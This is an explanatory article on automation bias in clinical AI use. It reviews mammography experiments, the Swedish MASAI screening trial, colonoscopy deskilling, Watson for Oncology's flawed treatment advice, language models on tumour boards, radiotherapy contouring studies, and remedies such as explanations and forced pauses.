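In experiments, wrong AI suggestions have led even very experienced radiologists to misread mammograms. But in a large Swedish trial of ordinary breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

The best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, used a simulated AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

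| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, which could lead to a needless biopsy in a clinic.

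Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists performed when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong, so each gap in performance combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Separating the two effects requires testing the same radiologists without AI.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The AI marked areas as suspicious. The researchers chose many cases that it got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

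On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The extra misses are omission errors. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe how this might happen in a busy screening session. The AI marks nothing, so the radiologist quickly signs the mammogram off as normal and misses a small tumour.

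Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Less searching may explain some of the missed cancers, but readers may also have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

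On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had marked, the share that readers correctly judged normal unexpectedly rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers may have been following the AI's low scores rather than doubting its marks. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark could carry a reassuringly low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI's marks scored 35 or less. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it.

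False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment outside cancer in which false marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

Computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, already carried a risk of omission errors because a radiologist could take an unmarked area as normal. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), several studies showed that introducing it could impair radiologists' performance.

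AI marks can also help radiologists by changing where they look. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half with cancer, and were more accurate with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. This shift helps when the tumour is inside a marked area, but it makes a tumour elsewhere easier to miss.

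### Skin cancer

Studies of skin cancer diagnosis have found large average benefits from AI. According to *Man, Machine, or Both*, a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues found that clinicians working with AI were more accurate than either alone, and that the least experienced clinicians gained the most.

A newer study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, found similar gains for clinicians, but those using the software did no better than the software alone. In the study, 41 clinicians sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven types. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with help from an AI model called PanDerm, which displayed a probability for each type. PanDerm alone scored 81%.

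The clinicians would also have averaged 81% if they had accepted PanDerm's top answer every time, so their average score is not enough to tell whether they weighed its advice or mostly copied it. If they corrected some of PanDerm's errors, they must have rejected a similar number of its correct answers.

These experiments also use preselected, cropped images. *Man, Machine, or Both* warns that public collections of skin images include too few people with darker skin, and that diagnostic accuracy is lower for them. A doctor who learns to trust the software on lighter skin may trust it just as much on darker skin, where it is wrong more often. A hospital could then see good average results while automation bias harmed patients with darker skin.

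In the timed pathology experiment described earlier, AI reduced experts' average error but sometimes led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

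1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. For scores of 8 or more, it also marked suspicious areas.
2. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of the reading.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

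*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed the women for at least two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. A cancer missed through an omission error at screening could show up later as an interval cancer, although some interval cancers are too small to see at screening or grow quickly afterwards. The table combines the results from both papers with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

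| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In one trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms barely changed. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

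AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, so not every extra cancer found represents a life saved. Finding a dangerous cancer earlier can still make treatment easier, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

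The radiologists did not simply accept the software's alarms. It flagged 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women, although the researchers had told them to recall every one unless the alarm was obviously false. But this doesn't show how they responded when the software missed a cancer, which is where Taib's readers did badly. The trial compared two complete screening procedures and did not record what each radiologist would have decided without AI.

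AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under standard screening. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it may point to a weakness, since screening can find more cancers overall while finding fewer of one type.

### Why the experiments and the trial differ

Taib's experiment and MASAI can both be right because the software fails much more often in a test designed to study its failures. Suppose a radiologist using AI finds 10 more of every 100 cancers the software marks (an invented figure) and 32 fewer of every 100 it misses (the figure from Taib's experiment). If the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, the radiologist finds nine extra cancers and overlooks about three that they would have found without AI. If it misses 35 of 100, as in Taib's test, the radiologist finds six or seven extra and overlooks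 11. With these figures, the radiologist finds fewer cancers with AI than without it once the software misses more than about 24% of them.

Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in Taib's test. Two-thirds of the test's mammograms showed cancer, but only about eight in 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If the software missed a tenth of these cancers, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about four that it had missed. This low number limits the harm but gives the radiologist little practice in catching the software's failures. Radiologists may learn of a miss only when the woman returns with cancer months later.

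Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. AI marks may therefore help radiologists more in screening, where cancer is rare, than in a test with many cancers. But radiologists may also be quicker to accept an unmarked mammogram as normal in screening, since nearly all unmarked mammograms there are normal. Taib's experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

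MASAI's reading procedure gave radiologists some protection against automation bias by hiding the software's marks at first, which encouraged them to search the whole image before the software directed their attention. The visible risk score still influenced them. The researchers intended this and hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would prevent false alarms and a high score would prompt a closer search. However, a low score on a mammogram with cancer could make the radiologist less careful.

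Under standard screening, two radiologists would have read the woman's mammogram without AI. In the AI group, only one radiologist read it, after seeing the low score, so there was no second reader to catch that error. Taib's results suggest that one reader with AI would miss 61% of such cancers. If two unaided readers each missed 29% independently, both would miss the same cancer only about 8% of the time. In practice, readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the gap would be smaller. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group still found more cancers overall, so the procedure must have gained more detections than it lost this way.

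The radiologist's expertise may also affect the balance. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* cites a study reporting that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. General radiologists may therefore benefit more from correct AI marks, although Dratsch's results suggest that incorrect marks also reduce accuracy more among less experienced readers.

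### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who get used to AI may also do worse when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The centres then used AI only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

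Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

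Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer.

But other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing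 the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below the original 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI normally helps this much, a lower rate even with AI suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed, though a large decline in the doctors' own performance could produce the same pattern.

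Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite the short period to argue that the doctors' abilities were unlikely to have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that AI eroded them so quickly. A change in attention is more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some trials may exaggerate its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the comparison groups of earlier colonoscopy trials may have done worse because they used AI at other times. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without examining each trial's design. MASAI could have the same problem, because radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. There is little sign of it in the detection rates, however, since radiologists without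 AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the trial's first analysis, according to Conti and colleagues, and 5.0 in the full trial.

### How loss of skill could make the bias worse

Automation bias affects a doctor's decision while she has the software's advice, whereas losing skill makes her do worse even when the software is off. A doctor who has kept all her skill could still follow a wrong suggestion, as some of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did.

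Automation bias can do more harm when doctors lose skill, because checking the AI's advice takes skill. In the earlier example, doctors checked 70 of the AI's 100 errors, caught 80% of those and missed 44 in total. If they lost skill and caught only 60%, they would miss 58, even if they checked just as often. They might also check less often. Goddard's review suggested that doctors with low confidence in their own judgement are more likely to accept bad advice.

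Trainees may be at greater risk because they could start using AI before they have learned to read images without it. In an editorial on Taib's study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in preparing young radiologists, AuntMinnie reports.

A decline in a doctor's skill can also make automation bias look milder than it is. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 patients. A doctor would diagnose 80 of them correctly on her own but diagnoses only 40 correctly with the AI, so she abandons half of her right answers. Years later, after her skill has declined, she would diagnose only 50 correctly on her own and diagnoses 30 correctly with the AI. Her measured rate of automation bias has fallen to 40%, because she now abandons 20 of 50 right answers, but ten more patients get the wrong diagnosis.

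## How does automation bias appear in the choice of cancer treatment?

Oncologists sometimes change a treatment plan after seeing software's advice. Researchers have rarely checked whether the new plan was better, so it is unclear how many of these changes result from automation bias. The evidence is stronger in radiotherapy, where doctors who edited software-drawn outlines of the area to treat left much of the software's error in place.

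A biopsy or a later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Treatment choices can rarely be checked this way, because surgery and radiotherapy may both be reasonable for the same tumour. *Analysis of large language model decision making* (Buonaiuto et al., 2026) describes the choice as a combination of the physician's expertise, the tumour's biology, and the patient's characteristics and preferences. The outcome also comes late, and if the cancer returns after three years, the doctor cannot see whether another treatment would have prevented it. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments misjudged a useless drug even though they saw every outcome immediately.

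All this makes a bad recommendation harder to recognise and automation bias harder to measure. Researchers usually measure the bias by counting switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so they need to know the right answer. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer*, four oncologists compared ChatGPT's suggestions for 91 patients with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan treatment together. The oncologists' ratings had a kappa of only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so a suggestion that looks wrong to one oncologist may look reasonable to another.

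### A frail patient and a single regimen

Automation bias could harm patients without anyone recording an error. For example, suppose 100 frail patients have advanced lung cancer, and the software displays only the standard treatment, a combination of two drugs. The combination gives them two more months of life on average than a gentler single drug, but puts more of them in hospital. If doctors explained both options to everyone, 60 patients would choose the gentler drug.

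| Of 100 patients | Doctors alone | Doctors with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Hear about the gentler drug | 80 | 50 |
| Prefer the gentler drug and get it | 48 | 30 |
| Would prefer the gentler drug but get the combination | 12 | 30 |
| Get a treatment that guidelines do not support | 0 | 0 |

With the software, 18 more patients get a treatment they would have declined. These are omission errors, because the doctors did not mention an option they would have mentioned without it. A hospital that checked the records against guidelines would find nothing wrong.

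The software might also leave out a clinical trial at another hospital. If the oncologist knew about the trial and would normally have mentioned it, her failure to do so is also automation bias. If she had never heard of it, the software failed to inform her but did not bias her. The omission can be hard to undo because some trials do not accept patients who have already started chemotherapy. A list of approved drugs, as in the FDA's chemotherapy examples, might not help, since the drug in the trial may not be approved yet.

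### Watson for Oncology

In 2012, IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train its Watson system to recommend cancer treatments. By 2018, 230 hospitals used the product, Watson for Oncology, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Watson showed oncologists several options for each patient and used colours to indicate which to prefer: green for "recommended", yellow for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". It also linked to supporting evidence.

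STAT based its report on slides that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented in mid-2017. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended a treatment that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and that no real patient received the recommendation.

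The slides did not mention any harm to patients. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, but the slides do not establish this.

In the slides, Norden blamed Watson's training. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using invented patients, with 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. Its advice therefore reflected those doctors' preferences. The cancer centre replied that old patient records do not always reflect the newest standards of care, which is a fair reason to use invented cases. But an IBM executive had said publicly that Watson had taken in data on all of the centre's past patients and their results. An oncologist who believed this incorrect claim might have trusted Watson too much even without a tendency to defer to computers.

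The slides are evidence of bad software, but they don't show that doctors followed its bad advice. Some clearly did not, including a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM that they could not use Watson for most cases.

### Why agreement was a poor measure

IBM and its partners promoted Watson with studies of how often it agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) covers nine such studies, with 2,463 patients. Norden's slides described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". S.P. Somashekhar, who led an early comparison in India, told Healio (2016) that his team had not tried to determine whether Watson or the doctors were more right.

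When Watson is judged by how often it agrees with doctors, a mistake they share counts as a success, and a case where Watson is right and the doctor is wrong counts as a failure, although advice could help most in such cases. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT that it cared less about agreement than about whether Watson would challenge doctors' thinking.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, used a better method. They compared Watson's green option with the treatment that doctors at a Thai hospital had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. Where the two differed, a panel of oncologists from the same hospital judged both without knowing which was which.

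| Result | Pairs of treatments |
|---|---|
| Identical | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's option unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' choice unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

If the doctors had always followed Watson, they would have replaced a treatment the panel judged acceptable with one it judged unacceptable in 47 pairs, and done the reverse in 19. In one of the 47, Watson recommended a chemotherapy combination that the panel considered too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer.

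However, that standard favoured the hospital's doctors, because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices. The panel also did not review cases where Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment, so any mistake they shared would have counted as acceptable.

### When doctors changed their plans after seeing Watson's advice

In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues asked a tumour board in India to choose a treatment for each patient, then showed it Watson's recommendations and evidence. The board changed its decision in 136 cases, or 13.6%. In 55% of these, it said Watson had provided recent evidence for a newer treatment. In 30%, it said Watson had offered an alternative better suited to the patient.

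Somashekhar and colleagues described the whole 13.6% as an advantage. But the board supplied the reasons for its own changes, and the researchers did not report an independent check of the new plans. The study would have produced the same figure if 100 of the changes had helped patients and 36 had harmed them.

*Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a study of a different, guideline-based program, and this study did assess whether the changed decisions were better. The review reports that when tumour boards changed a decision after using the program, the new decision was better 75% of the time. The other 25% may include changes that made no difference as well as harmful ones.

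*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) compared breast cancer specialists with oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. Each doctor chose treatments for women with breast cancer, then saw Watson's options alongside data on how other doctors had treated similar patients. The specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions, and the other oncologists changed about 39%.

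| Choices that Watson marked "not recommended" | Before seeing Watson | After seeing Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Other oncologists | 24.5% | 4.7% |

McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson had improved the non-specialists' decisions. But they judged those decisions by how well they agreed with Watson's advice, so a doctor who copied every option Watson marked green would have had a perfect score. The non-specialists also ended up agreeing with Watson more often than the specialists did. If the specialists had good reasons for some of their disagreements, some of the non-specialists' changes were probably for the worse.

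Older patients could be most at risk from such changes. During pilot testing, oncologists at the hospital noticed that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than their own preferences. For a 77-year-old with a small, early tumour, Watson recommended a three-drug chemotherapy, while two specialists chose hormone treatment. But for an 85-year-old, Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy.

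### Language models tested without doctors

Most studies of language models and tumour boards compare the model's answer with the board's decision, as the Watson studies did. In *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, ChatGPT agreed with the board on 76.4% of 100 patients, and disagreed mainly when it had not considered factors specific to the patient. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* reports 76% agreement with a board on 101 patients with tumours of the brain or nervous system. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* used 25 simulated head and neck cases and reports 84% agreement for ChatGPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3, a difference of two cases. Newer models have since replaced all these models.

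These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often two boards would agree. If two boards agreed on only 80% of cases, a model that agreed with one of them on 76% would be doing almost as well as another board. BEACON, a study that began in May 2026, should help show how often boards agree. According to TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, it gives 100 invented cases to five leading models and to two independent boards for each type of cancer. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking AI for Clinical Oncology decisioNmaking (BEACON)* lists a completion date of March 2027.

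Other researchers ask oncologists to rate the plans. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists scored 237 plans for 79 patients without knowing whether a model or an oncologist had written them. *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* found similar scores for four models' plans and the treatments that 27 patients received. But nearly all the scores were high, and the study was too small to show that the plans were equally good.

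*Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) tested a system called OncoBrain on cases that a language model had drafted and clinicians had edited. Specialists considered its plans acceptable and easy to supervise. However, an oncologist can still miss a mistake in a plan that seems easy to supervise. Testing whether oncologists catch mistakes would require planting some in the plans.

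AI agents, which can use other programs to complete a task, may be harder to check. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that analysed tissue slides and scans and searched medical databases. On 20 realistic cases, its decisions were much more accurate than those of GPT-4 alone. But to check a recommendation fully, an oncologist would have to check the slide analysis, scan measurements and search results as well as the final reasoning.

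### Effects on oncologists

Far fewer studies measure what oncologists do with a model's advice. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) introduced language models into a real tumour board. The models improved the board's recommendation in one case and otherwise mainly helped check that the information was complete. This suggests the board did not routinely defer to the models.

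According to the review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, tumor boards change about 15% of their decisions after seeing AI output. In one study it describes of stage II colon cancer, most of the changes added chemotherapy for patients the board had planned only to observe. The review suggests that the AI may have caught undertreatment, because the board changed its mind after seeing the advice, but a board with automation bias would also have changed its mind.

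The boards in that study agreed with the AI less often about elderly or frail patients, which is some evidence that they used their own judgement. The review warns that a less robust board might accept the extra treatment and harm such patients. It adds that no prospective trial has measured whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

A randomised trial in China may provide better evidence. FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes a plan for 40 junior clinicians to write tumour board reports on 20 patients, with or without a language model. The trial will compare how accurate the clinicians' recommendations are and how long they take to write the reports. To detect automation bias, the researchers would also need to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong.

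None of these studies gave oncologists deliberately wrong treatment advice and compared their choices with those of oncologists who had no advice, so they don't directly measure how often automation bias affects the choice between cancer drugs, or between drugs and surgery. Such an experiment is possible even when there is no single right answer, because some treatments are clearly wrong. Researchers could recommend bevacizumab for invented patients with severe bleeding and count how many oncologists accept it. The error would be harder to detect in the frail patients' example, where the treatment is acceptable but not what the patient would choose.

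### Machine-drawn outlines in radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, a doctor outlines the target and the nearby organs on a scan so that the treatment team can plan the dose. Software can draw a first outline for the doctor to edit. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 specialists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds said they used AI for this in routine practice. Outlines suit research on automation bias because researchers can measure errors in them in millimetres.

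Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, studied bladder cancer treatment in which doctors update the outline at each session because the bladder changes shape. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers found 13 places where two algorithms drew the edge of the target more than 5 mm apart.
2. They used nearby landmarks, such as bone, to establish where the edge should be.
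3. Thirteen physicians edited both algorithms' drafts in separate sessions, without knowing which algorithm had drawn them.
4. The researchers measured how far each edited edge was from the correct position.

The worse draft led to the worse final outline in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. On average, the physicians removed only about 30% of the error:

error after editing ≈ 0.7 × error in the draft

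If the draft outline was 10 mm off, it was still about 7 mm off after physicians edited it. The most effective physician removed 57% of the error, while the least effective removed none on average. Physicians with more than two years' experience of drawing outlines did slightly better than those with less.

The physicians made larger corrections to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they usually stopped correcting too soon, which resembles anchoring. Combining all 13 physicians' outlines still left about 62% of the error, so a second opinion may help little if both doctors start from the same draft.

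The same physician edited both drafts of each place, so differences in skill or anatomy can't easily explain the result. But the researchers chose places where the algorithms disagreed, and nobody drew the outlines by hand for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the physicians would have done better without a draft.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with two experienced oncologists in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*. The table shows how much the oncologists' outlines of the target overlapped with a reference outline that three experts agreed on. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

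| Outline of the target | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI draft, edited by the oncologist | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Editing improved the AI's draft, but both oncologists were more accurate when they drew the outlines by hand. The overlap between their outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the AI, even though the outlines moved further from the reference, so a study that measured only agreement would have reported an improvement. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited drafts overlapped with the reference about as well as the hand-drawn outlines did.

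The oncologists may have shown automation bias or, as Arjmandi and colleagues suggest, they may have deliberately accepted outlines they considered good enough, to save time. Interviews or recordings of the editing could help show whether they chose to leave the error or failed to notice it. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, an earlier study of a different type of drawing software, found no significant bias in 96 judgements of whether outlines needed correction, but it could have missed a small effect.

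The effect on patients is also uncertain. When Arjmandi and colleagues made a new treatment plan for each outline, all the plans met the hospital's dose requirements, but a plan can deliver the right dose to an outline that is in the wrong place. In Guberina's experiment, with a 3 mm safety margin around the target, 23% of the test areas would still have received too low a dose after the physicians' corrections. A 7 mm margin reduced this to 8%, but a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

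The underdosed areas were small, typically about 1.4% of the target. Algorithm errors that fell in different places at each session would partly cancel out over the course of treatment, but the same error repeated every time could leave one part of the target underdosed throughout.

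## What reduces automation bias in clinical use?

Researchers have reduced automation bias in experiments but have not eliminated it, and most remedies take extra time or reduce the benefit of correct advice. Both drawbacks matter, because a hospital could prevent every commission error by switching its software off, but it would also lose the benefit of the software's correct advice.

### Explanations

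An AI tool's explanation of its suggestion is meant to help a doctor spot bad reasoning. For example, software that reads chest X-rays can highlight the parts of the image that most influenced its prediction. If it highlights the shoulder when it predicts pneumonia, the doctor has a reason to reject the prediction.

Jabbour's trial tested explanations of this kind. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports how many percentage points their accuracy changed under each condition.

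| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes no benefit. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which were visible signs of a problem with the model.

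*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the scan areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Language models can give written explanations, which a doctor may find easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than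 those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

The researchers' figures give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare answer. With the list, they gave the model's wrong first answer even more often. Part of the gain came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still helped after adjusting statistically for this difference, perhaps because radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses. Such explanations may therefore reduce under-reliance more than they reduce automation bias.

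The step-by-step answers also took longer to read. They averaged 189 words and the bare answers 63, which adds about half a minute per case at an ordinary reading speed.

### Forcing a moment of thought

Explanations may fail to reduce automation bias because people don't study each one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts this habit at the time of the decision. In a hospital, it could be a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis or a requirement to rule out one alternative.

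The researchers tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving an initial answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

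| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced thought more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. The table implies that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that drop, which could be due to chance. At these rates, forced thought would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 21% of the time. A hospital might still accept the drop if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice.

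People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Doctors who resent a pause may learn to click through it, and a 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's day. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more, so these designs may be least effective for the doctors who most need them.

The participants were not clinicians and nobody's health depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may be different on a hospital ward. The result still suggests that a remedy has to interrupt the decision. Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" beside each direction, but they could ignore it, and the prompt made no difference.

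### Reading before the AI's answer appears

If a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result, the result cannot shape her first impression, and she notices when it disagrees with her own reading. In the carbohydrate experiment, however, the results of answering first did not differ significantly from those of the other two designs. Answering first also does not fully protect doctors, since the general practitioners in Goddard's study did so and still sometimes switched to a wrong prescription.

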